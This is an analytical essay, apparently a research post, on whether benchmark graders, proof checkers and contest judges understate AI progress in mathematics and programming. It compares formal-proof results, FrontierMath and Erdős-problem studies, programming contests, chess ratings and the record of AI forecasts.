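Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, points out that experts must still check the formal statement. This is fairly easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib already defines the function it concerns, but harder elsewhere. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people wrote and reviewed formal statements of theorems from 50 papers. AI models then found mistakes in the statements for 11 of those papers. In another seven cases, the paper itself omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. Formal Conjectures, a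 library of open problems, holds 3,604 statements and had merged 511 fixes for wrong ones by October 2026.

A wrong statement can cause either kind of grading mistake. If it is easier than the intended theorem, a system gets false credit for proving it, and if it is much harder, a system that could have settled the real question may get no credit.

A model can also miss out on credit in Lean when it finds a correct argument but fails to turn it into code. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The proof took 18 pages, but according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof used a deep result that Mathlib didn't contain.

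As systems improve, they probably miss less credit for correct arguments they fail to formalise, because they also get better at writing Lean. Scores would then rise faster than the share of problems the systems can solve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system finds correct arguments for 10% of the problems on a test and formalises half of them, so it scores 5%. Its successor finds correct arguments for 20% of the problems and formalises nine-tenths of them, so it scores 18%. The score is 3.6 times as high, although the share of problems solved has only doubled.

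### Exam scores and open problems

When Tier 4 of FrontierMath opened in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.2 Pro later solved 15 of 48 problems (31%). GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch AI corrected the test in between, but the true rise was nearly as large as the reported one. If the old version rejected 38% of right answers, a score of 5% on it would correspond to a true success rate of about 8%.

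Astra also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no other AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to a Chinese press report, Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Jay Pantone, who wrote the problem, said earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own. Shortcuts can work on Tier 4 because only the final answer is graded. When the tier opened, models had solved a total of three problems, and those solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models hadn't justified.

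From September on, the exam had almost nothing left to measure, but AI kept solving open problems. In July, Alpöge had used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which held that a polynomial map always has a polynomial inverse if the determinant of its matrix of partial derivatives is a nonzero constant. Anyone with algebra software can check such a counterexample by computing the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. In August, OpenAI published results on ten open problems, each with a Lean proof, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Kakaes reports in *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch in Quanta, that 10,000 OpenAI agents settled a famous question in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

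Work on the Riemann hypothesis gives a rough record of progress without any exam. The hypothesis says that all the "nontrivial" zeros of the zeta function lie on the line down the middle of a strip. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that Claude had failed to prove it but had raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. In October, an OpenAI model proved that no zeros lie in the outer eighth of the strip on either side. In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the whole hypothesis. These results show large gains over months in which the best Tier 4 scores could hardly rise, although a forecaster couldn't plot them as one curve because they came from two companies and measure different things.

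For a forecaster who watched only exams, Manheim was right that a measured curve can flatten while ability keeps rising. But the cause was mostly a task ceiling rather than the one he describes. Tier 4 ran out of problems, while its graders could still recognise a right answer.

A result about the six-dimensional sphere comes closer to his argument. In August, Alpöge and Claude found a "complex structure" on it, a consistent way of describing its points with complex numbers. Mathematicians had wondered since 1947 whether one existed, and an influential 1996 paper had claimed that it couldn't. A grader who used that paper as an answer key would have marked Claude wrong. At first, reading the new proof did little to settle the question, because it was nearly 100 pages long and the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid called it "so poorly written that it will take a while to check". Boris Alexeev of OpenAI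 then proved a version of the statement formally. Abouzaid told Kakaes that this was making mathematicians confident in the result, although they had only begun to work out how the formal proof relates to Alpöge's.

At least one expert also did all the computations he needed to satisfy himself that the argument was true. This was Phillip Engel, who wrote a clearer account of it. So experts can sometimes recognise work that had been beyond them, if they have a good enough reason to spend a long time on it.

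### Tao's objections to the record

A list of famous successes doesn't show how often AI succeeds. In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao said that most of the evidence had "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". Adamczewski and Bloom summarise his four objections:

- Companies announce successes and not failures, so nobody knows the success rate.
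- They often don't disclose how many attempts a result took or what the computing cost.
- Skilled mathematicians may have guided the model, and the prompts that would show this are usually secret.
- Much of a "new" solution may already be in the literature, and so in the model's training data.

Adamczewski and Bloom add that different models seldom attempt the same problems, so the record doesn't show which model is better or when an ability first appeared. If a company first tries a problem in October and solves it then, forecasters can't assume the ability was new, because an earlier model might have solved it too.

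### OpenAI's results on 372 problems

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 deals with the first objection better than most announcements. It contains 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, and OpenAI disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI therefore chose to publish the model's work on about 9% of the problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%.

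The release does less well on Tao's other points. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs. Leech and colleagues say the results took an average of three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing each, but they think the result about the zeta function, which didn't come from the standard procedure, took far more.

Complete Lean proofs cover 42% of the problems, or about 156. The main remaining risk for these is that a formal statement doesn't match the original problem, and nobody had confirmed the matches when Leech and colleagues wrote. About a fifth of the statements in the *Annals* dataset were wrong before its AI audit. If the same share were wrong here, about 125 results would still hold.

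Some of the other problems have partial Lean proofs, which may cover less than a reader would expect. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) reports that in one group of nine manuscripts, the formal proofs cover only the "engineering lemmas" of four. OpenAI warns in its notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that some results without formal proofs "could have issues".

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of a single sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error broke the argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. By 10 October, OpenAI had repaired another 14. If each of those was a separate manuscript, 17 of the 722 (2.4%) had a known problem after four days.

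Four days is a short time to read 722 manuscripts, so the 2.4% includes only the problems people had found by then and is not an estimate of the total.

The sign error also shows how mistakes can spread when results depend on one another. The release includes a proof that no algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions, a long-open version of Hilbert's tenth problem. It relies on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed by 10 October. If each of the three proofs independently had a 95% chance of being right, the final result would have about an 86% chance of being fully proved.

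### Google DeepMind's Erdős study

An earlier study directly counted the failures among unchecked answers. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues gave Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia all 700 problems then listed as open on a website of Erdős's conjectures (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). The agent included an AI verifier that assessed proofs written in ordinary language and rejected those it classified as wrong. The verifier passed 212 answers. Mathematicians reviewed these and reached a clear verdict on 200.

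| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for a problem that Erdős didn't mean | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

More than two-thirds of the answers that the AI verifier accepted were wrong. Its approval multiplied the odds that an answer was technically correct by about 4.6 if it rejected no correct answers, and by less if it rejected some. This is useful for deciding which answers to read first, but a forecaster who counted the verifier's approvals would have recorded 212 solved problems when the true number was 13.

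Only five of the 13 solutions were new as far as the researchers could tell, and their experts thought none of the five was worth a research paper on its own. The other eight were in earlier papers. Aletheia located five of those and rediscovered three independently. The researchers had counted nine new solutions until they checked the literature and the problem statements more carefully.

A proof checker would have rejected the 137 flawed answers, but it could have accepted many of the 50 that solved the wrong problem. Many of those 50 went wrong because a technical term had more than one valid meaning. In one case, the website had copied a problem accurately from a paper by Erdős, and experts concluded that Erdős had written it down wrongly. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a similar outcome in a search that did use Lean, in which a different AI agent tried 353 formal statements of Erdős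 problems and settled nine. The nine statements belonged to seven problems, and the agent had unambiguously resolved only four of them.

The 68.5% failure rate isn't directly comparable with the 2.4% for OpenAI's release, because Aletheia was an older system and Feng and colleagues reported every answer that passed their verifier, while OpenAI published a selection. Applying the older rate to OpenAI's release is probably much too harsh, but it gives a pessimistic estimate. About 68 of the 216 results without complete Lean proofs would be correct. Adding the 125 from above gives 193 of the 372, or just over half the release.

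### Tests that count the failures

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark designed to meet most of Tao's objections. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website of Erdős problems, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that he considered especially interesting and difficult. Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with no human help, and may spend up to $300 and 72 hours. It must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. Allowing either answer avoids a weakness of Epoch AI's other test of open problems, which asks for objects that may not exist. Epoch AI estimates that 10–40% of the problems in that test have no solution of the required kind, so even a perfect model might score no higher than 60%.

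The table compares the scores at the launch in September 2026 with scores on the corrected Tier 4.

| Model | Tier 4 | FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 72.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 3% |

Tier 4 had few unsolved problems left, while scores on the new test had barely risen above zero. Three models with clearly different exam scores all got zero on the new test, which shows that a test can hide progress at the bottom of its range as well as at the top. A forecaster who had only the new test would have seen no progress until Astra.

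Astra's score of 3% means it solved two of the 68 problems. It also disproved the oldest of Erdős's conjectures, posed in 1931, but received no credit because the attempt cost too much, at $405. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved five of the problems at least once, at a total cost of over $220,000. Another 172 attempts, on 56 of the remaining problems, all failed. The official score therefore depends on the budget and the burden of writing everything in Lean, as well as on mathematical ability.

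By 29 October, people and AI systems together had solved 17 of the benchmark's 68 problems, many of them in OpenAI's October release. Before the benchmark opened, Bloom had estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems this difficult. The 17 can't be treated as a benchmark score, because budgets were unlimited and the number of attempts is unknown. Still, a quarter of the problems, which an expert had chosen for their difficulty, were solved in about two months.

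First Proof, a non-profit project, uses expert graders but controls the other test conditions. Its problems come from mathematicians' unpublished research, so each has a solution that no model can have read. In the third batch (First Proof, 2026), five AI systems had 24 hours to solve ten problems whose human solutions were at most 12 pages long. Thirty experts then met for two days to grade the answers without knowing which system had written them. Wrong answers lost marks, to encourage systems to submit nothing when they had no proof.

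ProofCouncil, a system that calls GPT-6 Astra many times and checks the results, solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888. Astra by itself solved seven for $36. Each had solved two fewer in the previous batch. A system built on Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, solved none, and every answer it submitted contained major errors.

These experts had no trouble recognising correct proofs, which counts against the idea that human graders had already become the limit in mathematics. But they were grading short proofs of results that people had already proved. The test is also close to its task ceiling, since one system solved nine of the ten problems and every problem was solved by at least one system. Harder problems would have longer proofs, and thirty experts could grade fewer of those in two days.

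Sceptics can point to Astra's three failures. The model scored 97.6% on an exam that marks final answers, but it produced correct full proofs for only seven of ten problems. Ten problems is a small sample, and the exam used different ones, but the comparison suggests that a correct final answer is easier to produce than a correct proof.

### Fields without a proof checker

Each of the three views fits part of what happened in mathematics. Gains well beyond the exams were real, as Manheim would expect, and experts sometimes needed Lean to be sure of them. Many unchecked claims were false, as the sceptics would expect. People replaced Tier 4 with a harder test before scores on Tier 4 reached the ceiling, as Burnham would expect, although the new test showed no difference between models until Astra.

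It is harder to tell whether medicine, law or business would look similar, because mathematics may be unusual. Developers can use a proof checker to train a model as well as to grade it, so AI may be better at this kind of work. First Proof offers some evidence for this. Its experts also graded citations and clarity, which Lean can't judge, and the systems did worse on these than on correctness for the same problems. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations. Nine of ProofCouncil's ten answers were correct, but a third of its answers got a negative average score for clarity.

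Ability transfers unevenly, even between fields where computers can check the results. Epoch AI's *AI in math* includes separate versions of the organization's capabilities index for mathematics and software. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra set the record in mathematics, with 170, but scored 164 in software, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. These differences are small enough to be consistent with a large shared ability, but they mean that a forecaster can't infer the exact date of an advance in one field from a date in the other.

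Computers can't check every part of mathematics. For example, no program can decide whether a new conjecture is worth years of work. Adamczewski and Bloom note that their test measures whether AI can solve problems, not whether it can find good ones. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that discovering the right statement is often much harder than proving it.

The six-dimensional sphere and the Erdős study suggest how hard it is for experts in such fields to judge AI answers. In the first case, an AI produced a badly written argument that contradicted the published literature but was correct. In the second, an AI produced 200 answers that another AI had approved, and most were wrong. An expert who dismissed all 200 would have been right about the mathematics about two times in three, and right that the answer didn't solve the intended problem more than nine times in ten. Mathematicians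 could identify the correct arguments by computing, consulting the literature or using Lean, but a doctor usually needs a clinical trial to check an unusual treatment recommendation.

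## What programming contests and rated games show

In programming contests, as in formal mathematics, a program grades the work. Some of the world's best programmers also attempt the same problems as the AI, under nearly the same rules. If AI progress slowed near the best human level even in these contests, graders' opinions couldn't be the cause, and flat scores on expert-graded tests might also reflect a real slowdown. Chess engines allow the same comparison over several decades.

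### How a contest program gets its score

Contestants submit code, and a judging system runs it on hidden inputs and checks that it produces the right outputs within time and memory limits. Problem setters need a way to check the outputs, but they don't have to understand or approve a contestant's method. For small inputs, they can find the right outputs with a slow program that tries every possibility. A contestant who invents a better algorithm than theirs therefore gets full credit. However, code that runs a hundred times faster than the limit scores no higher than code that barely meets it.

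*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules of the two best-known contests. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), for school students, has six problems worth up to 100 points each. Each problem has subtasks with different limits on the input, so a correct but slow program can earn some of the points. At the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams, a program must pass every hidden test to count, and time breaks ties.

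Hidden tests can still give false credit. A route-finding program that goes wrong only when two routes are equally long will pass if no test contains such a case. A program that is too slow on the worst inputs will pass if the tests leave them out. *LiveOIBench*, a benchmark made from official olympiad problems, is partly a response to coding benchmarks with weak tests or leaked examples. When Ficek and colleagues collected 22,000 problems for training, they checked each set of tests by running programs known to be right or wrong. This finds tests that miss familiar mistakes, but may not find tests that miss new ones.

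### Contests with a fixed set of problems

A contest with a fixed set of problems has a task ceiling, and AI systems have reached it at two major finals. The table compares the best AI and human results.

| Contest | Best human result | Best AI result | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICPC World Finals, September 2025 | 11 problems | 12 problems (OpenAI) | 12 problems |
| AtCoder algorithm final, 2026 | 4,300 points | 8,300 points (OpenAI) | 8,300 points |
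| IOI, August 2026 | 498.27 points | 535.4 points (Nvidia) | 600 points |

The human result for the World Finals comes from ICPC's final scoreboard (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports that OpenAI sent its programs to an official judge, who evaluated them alongside the human entries. Lin and Cheng's *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten problems, including one that no human team solved. ICPC confirmed that Google's solutions were correct, but didn't validate the system that wrote them.

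OpenAI solved every problem and the best human team missed only one, so no system could have led by more than one problem. Time can separate contestants who solve the same number of problems. ICPC adds up the minutes from the start of the contest to each accepted solution, plus 20 for each earlier wrong attempt at that problem. Gemini's total for its ten problems was 677 minutes, against 1,116 for the University of Tokyo's ten. But speed depends on computing power as well as skill, and Nvidia used up to 760 processors at the IOI.

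There is no newer World Finals result to compare. The organisers had scheduled the next finals for November 2026, but ICPC now lists them for 4–9 April 2027.

AtCoder, a Japanese contest company, invites about a dozen of the world's best programmers to each of its finals. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system solved all five problems in the algorithm final, including two that no human solved. After two hours and several attempts, the system had not solved the two hardest problems, but it solved one after about three hours and the other later. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said the system typically solved all the problems from earlier contests in under an hour.

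Nvidia's result at the IOI left some room for improvement. Its system beat the human champion, Xu Qiwen, by 37 points, while a perfect score would have beaten him by 102 (Xu's score is from People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad*, 2026). Ficek and colleagues ran the system during the contest under the contestants' limits on time and submissions, but without the organisers' supervision. Five later runs of a simpler version scored between 495.0 and 545.8, so even a system that usually beats the champion can sometimes lose.

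Benchmarks built from contest problems have the same task ceiling. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of olympiad-level problems, Ficek and colleagues measured 83.8% for GLM 5.2, the best of the ten models they compared. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives 53% as the level AI had reached by the end of 2025. But Ficek and colleagues measured 66.4% for gpt-oss-120b, a model from 2025, which is already above Todd's figure. Todd's figure must therefore come from different problems or settings, so the 31-point gap between it and GLM 5.2's score doesn't measure progress in 2026.

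### Ratings that need strong opponents

Codeforces, a contest website, rates contestants by how they place against each other. These ratings become imprecise when one contestant beats everyone. Suppose an AI system places above the same opponent in all 20 rounds they enter. By the usual 95% standard, its true chance of placing higher in a round is at least 86%, which corresponds to a lead of about 320 points on the Elo scale. The results set no upper limit on that lead. A system 800 points ahead would win all 20 rounds about four times in five, and one 2,000 points ahead would almost always do so. Telling these two systems apart would require stronger opponents, or problems that only one of them could solve.

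A round on 21 November 2026 shows how few people can still serve as a comparison. Only one of the 519 contestants, all in the website's top division, solved a problem about a game played with numbered pieces. He was rated 3,659 and solved it almost 110 minutes into the two-hour contest. NetEase's *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026) reports that five days later OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra returned a program for the same problem in 12.5 minutes and Google's Gemini 4 Neon did so in 15.5. The models had only this problem to work on, whereas he had seven to solve in the two hours.

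The testers checked these programs against a slow but reliable program instead of submitting them to Codeforces. They found no mistakes on about 10,000 small cases, with at most four pieces a side. On six large cases, they could only check that the two models' programs agreed. Both models used the same rule for deciding who wins, so a flaw in the rule could have given both programs the same wrong answer. The programs are probably right, but this check was weaker than Codeforces' own.

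Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got no credit because it returned a command to test its idea instead of a solution. The testers had switched off the tools it needed to run the command, so a forecaster would learn little from this result about whether Claude could solve the problem.

### Contests where a better solution always scores more

AtCoder's heuristic contests set optimisation problems, such as finding a short delivery route through many towns. Each program is scored on how good its solution is, so a solution better than any expert's gets a higher score. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* notes that today's computers cannot find the best possible solutions to problems of this kind. The best possible solution is still a task ceiling, but nobody knows where it is, and it may be far above what experts achieve.

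In the 2026 final, contestants worked on one problem over two days. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* explains that the scores shown during the contest were provisional and that the final ranking used separate inputs, so a program tuned too closely to the provisional inputs would lose its advantage.

AI went from good to dominant in these contests in little more than a year. In May 2025, Sakana AI's agent placed 21st among about 1,000 people in an ordinary heuristic contest. In the 2025 world final, OpenAI's model came second to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) reports that Dębiak scored about 1.81 trillion points to the model's 1.65 trillion, a margin of 9.5%. Sakana AI's *First AI Agent to Win a Competitive Optimization Programming Contest* reports that the company's agent later won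 an ordinary contest against 804 people, using $1,300 of computing.

OpenAI won the 2026 final, although the organisers had chosen a problem meant to suit people. In Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, but stressed that this was hard to predict.

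Even an open-ended score has no natural unit for the size of a lead. Suppose the shortest possible delivery route is 100 km, the best human finds one of 110 km, and an AI finds one of 105 km. The AI's route is about 5% shorter than the human's, but it cuts the unnecessary distance in half. Nobody can calculate the second figure without knowing the length of the shortest route. The 2025 and 2026 finals also used different problems, so their margins wouldn't be comparable even with exact scores for both.

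### Chess engines after Deep Blue

The Swedish Chess Computer Association has the longest record for testing Manheim's claim about the decade after Deep Blue's 1997 victory. It plays programs against one another on standard hardware and rates them from the results.

*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gives the best program on its first list, in 1984, a rating of 1,631. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, the best program passed the best human in 2006, when Rybka was rated 2,902 and Garry Kasparov 2,851. *A closer look at chess scalings* gives 2005, with a different program. So the best ordinary programs passed the best humans eight or nine years after Deep Blue. The lead was small at first, since Rybka's 51 points correspond to an expected score of 57%, counting a draw as half a win.

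Matches against people are consistent with this. In 2002 and 2003, Vladimir Kramnik played one match against a leading program and Kasparov played two. All three matches were tied, but their 18 games in total are too few to rule out a lead of about 100 rating points for either side. Programs on ordinary desktop computers then won matches decisively in 2005 and 2006, the second against Kramnik, who was world champion.

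If "far better" means an expected score of 90%, engines needed a lead of 382 points. The best engine rating rose by an average of 58 points a year from 1984 to 2006, and at that pace engines would have reached this lead in about 2012. But AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* (2020) finds one notable jump in 2008, worth about four years of normal progress, which moves the date to around 2009. Manheim's decade is therefore about right, or slightly short.

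The date of the crossing is uncertain for two reasons. First, the Swedish list covers programs on standard computers, and the strongest machines of any kind were probably ahead of it. Deep Blue was a supercomputer built for chess. So was Hydra, a later machine that played its last game in 2006, and a member of its team estimated its rating at over 3,000. Second, engines get their ratings mostly by playing engines and people mostly by playing people, so the two scales may not match. An error of 50 points would move the crossing by about a year.

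### Why draws make strong engines look closer

Strong engines rarely make the clear mistakes that lose games, so most games between them from the normal starting position end in draws. A draw counts as half a win for each side, which pulls both scores towards 50% and narrows the rating gap. The table shows a player who wins three-quarters of the games that aren't drawn.

| Share of games drawn | Stronger player's score | Rating lead |
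|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 191 points |
| 50% | 62.5% | 89 points |
| 90% | 52.5% | 17 points |

Draws can hide even complete superiority. An engine that never loses to its rival but wins only one game in 50 scores 51%, which is a lead of just 7 rating points. If new engines kept improving while draws became more common, their ratings would level off, even without any errors in grading moves.

Organisers of engine tournaments reduce this problem by starting games from positions that favour one side. More of these games have a winner, so they separate the engines better. But they measure something slightly different, because a strong engine would never have allowed some of these positions to arise. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most players believe, there is also a limit on how far a perfect engine could outscore one that almost never makes a losing mistake.

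This compression is strongest between engines that are already far better than people, so it can't explain a slowdown near the human level. The Swedish ratings show no such slowdown. AI Impacts describes progress from 1984 to 2018 as steady apart from a jump in 2008, which came after engines had passed the best humans.

### Whether progress slowed near the best human level

At the International Olympiad in Informatics, OpenAI's system scored better than 49% of contestants in 2024 and 98% in 2025, when it finished behind five of the 330 humans. In 2026, Nvidia's system beat everyone. In percentiles, the gain was 49 points in the first year and at most two in the second. This apparent slowdown comes from the scale, because no system can place above first.

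Points don't give a better trend, because the problems change every year. The score needed for an IOI gold medal fell from 438.3 in 2025 to 361.12 in 2026, probably because the problems were harder. A score of 500 would therefore have been more impressive in 2026.

AtCoder's finals give clearer evidence. In 2025, OpenAI's models weren't good enough to enter the algorithm division, but in 2026 its system solved every problem. Minaiev said that six months earlier OpenAI couldn't have solved most of them. In the heuristic division, where scores weren't capped at the human level, OpenAI went from narrowly losing to winning by a wide margin. These results are hard to reconcile with a barrier at the level of the best humans, although two finals with different problems can't establish an exact rate of progress.

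Contests and chess help Manheim's case in one respect. They show that AI trained on human work need not stop near the expert level, so a plateau there on an expert-graded test does not prove that the AI has reached a natural limit. They also answer part of the sceptics' case, because a fluent explanation earns no points when hidden tests decide the score.

But contest graders, like proof checkers, can help a system improve as well as measure it. Ficek and colleagues' system submitted ten programs per problem, received each program's points on each subtask, and used those scores to write the next ten. On the 2025 IOI problems, the average score of their larger model rose from 344 after one round to 502 after five. Without the later rounds, it wouldn't have reached the gold-medal score. A system that recommends medical treatments doesn't get such feedback within minutes, so its progress could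 actually slow near the level of the doctors it learned from, and a flat curve would then be correct.

### Contest skill and amounts of ability

Contest problems are a narrow kind of programming. The problem statement is complete, the program is usually short, and hidden tests determine whether it works. Ordinary software work involves unclear requests and large existing codebases, and other people have to maintain the result. METR's study of software maintainers found that passing the tests is often not enough in this kind of work.

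Training aimed at contests can also raise contest scores a lot on its own. Ficek and colleagues trained a small model on contest problems and worked solutions, which raised its score on LiveCodeBench Pro from 17.6% to 71.6%. They warn that their findings may not apply beyond competitive programming. A forecaster who treated the 54-point gain as a general advance in AI would probably expect too much from the model on other tasks.

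Another limit of ratings is that win rates depend on how consistent competitors are as well as how good they are. Suppose one sprinter averages 10.0 seconds over 100 metres and another averages 10.1, a 1% difference in speed. If each runner's times typically vary by 0.03 seconds, the faster one wins about 99% of races, a lead of some 800 Elo points. If their times vary by 0.2 seconds instead, the faster one wins 64% of races, a lead of about 100 points. Similarly, part of a chess engine's huge rating lead over people comes from almost never making a losing mistake, rather than from finding much better moves.

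## Whether forecasts were late because of graders

Manheim concludes that forecasts will run late when graders miss the best work. By late 2026, enough forecasts had come due to compare this prediction with what happened.

The three views imply different patterns. If Manheim is right, forecasts should be latest where experts judge the work, and more accurate where a program or a later event settles the result. If the sceptics are right, forecasts should be too early where experts judge, because false credit makes the trend too steep. If grader limits matter little, any lateness should be unrelated to the kind of grader.

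Whether a grader ceiling can make a forecast late also depends on what settles the forecast. If the same faulty grader settles it, the correct answers it marks wrong lower the score and make the forecast look too optimistic. A grader ceiling therefore can't explain why a score beats its forecast on an unchanged test. It can make a forecast late only if something better than the original grader settles the forecast, such as a corrected answer key, a proof checker or a later event.

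### The record

In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He had made some of them for a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy specialists, people in the industry, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have an outstanding record of predicting world events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys, with 339 experts. The Institute reported later surveys in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

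Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a group that was more optimistic about AI, the 421 people who answered a survey by AI Digest, a publication about AI trends. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

The table gives the median forecast of each group.

| Forecast | What settled it | Predicted | Outcome | Forecast was |
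|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves a major open mathematics problem | Proof checker | about 2054 | 2026 | Too late |
| AI Digest survey: FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Faulty answer key | 40% | 40.7% | Close |
| AI Digest survey: SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | Test programs, some too narrow | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| AI Digest survey: Cybench (security puzzles), end of 2025 | Exact match with a secret text | 62% | 82% | Too low |
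| AI Digest survey: OSWorld (computer use), end of 2025 | Checking programs | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| AI Digest survey: yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Customers' payments | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Expert panel: FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Faulty answer key | 31% | 40.7% | Too low |
| Todd: FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Answer key, corrected in June 2026 | 32% | 94% by September | Too low |
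| Expert panel: hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Hidden tests | 14% | at least 33%, soon after the survey | Too low |
| Todd: LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Hidden tests | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 | Too low |
| Expert panel: longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Mostly programs | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May | Probably too low |
| Superforecasters: yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Customers' payments | $90 billion | $100 billion by July | Too low |

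Most of these forecasts were too low, and many of the large misses involved no expert judge. Cybench scores models on whether they find secret text, and the AI Digest respondents still underestimated the score by 20 points. Their revenue forecast was barely half the true figure.

The LiveCodeBench Pro misses look larger in percentages than in numbers of problems because the hard section had only 15 problems, according to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute post. The experts' forecast of 14% was about two problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five (33%), and Todd's 53% would be eight if it comes from the same set. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The forecast was still too low, and the hidden tests gave full credit to any program that worked within the limits.

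An older tournament had similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models scored much higher than participants expected on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, three tests with answer keys. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most. Because the recorded scores exceeded the forecasts, graders failing to credit good answers can't explain the surprise.

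Grader errors probably explain little of the largest miss in the table. More than 1,000 AI researchers answered the December 2024 survey, and their median date for AI solving a problem of the kind it solved in 2026 was 28 years too late. Benchmarks that hid AI's ability in mathematics could have misled them, but the best FrontierMath score before that month was 2%, and correcting the answer key would have raised it to only about 3.5%. OpenAI's o3 then scored 24%, which would have been about 42% on a corrected key. That correction is larger, but a score of 42% is still a long way from solving problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades.

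Forecasters stayed cautious even when better scores were available. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. The seven problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, each carry a million-dollar prize. Epoch AI had released the corrected FrontierMath on 12 June, so these forecasters could probably see that AI was solving most of it.

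Todd had given a 7% chance of such a solution by December 2027. He says he didn't expect FrontierMath to saturate so fast. He also thought there might be a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. A perfect grader wouldn't have prevented this second mistake, because it was about what a score meant for other work.

### The two versions of FrontierMath

Todd's figures for FrontierMath, 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, come from different versions of the test. The corrected version didn't exist until June 2026, so the 40% must come from the faulty one. That version had a grader ceiling of about 57%, so the 94% must come from the corrected one.

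Dividing the old score by that ceiling puts both figures on the same scale:

40.7% / 0.57 ≈ 71%

GPT-5.5 Pro's scores on both versions lead to a similar estimate. Its old score was about 60% of its new one, and at that ratio, 40.7% on the old version would be 68% on the new one. So scores probably rose from about 70% to 94% between the end of 2025 and September 2026. That is a rise of about 24 points, compared with 53 or 54 in the published figures, so more than half of the apparent jump came from changing the key.

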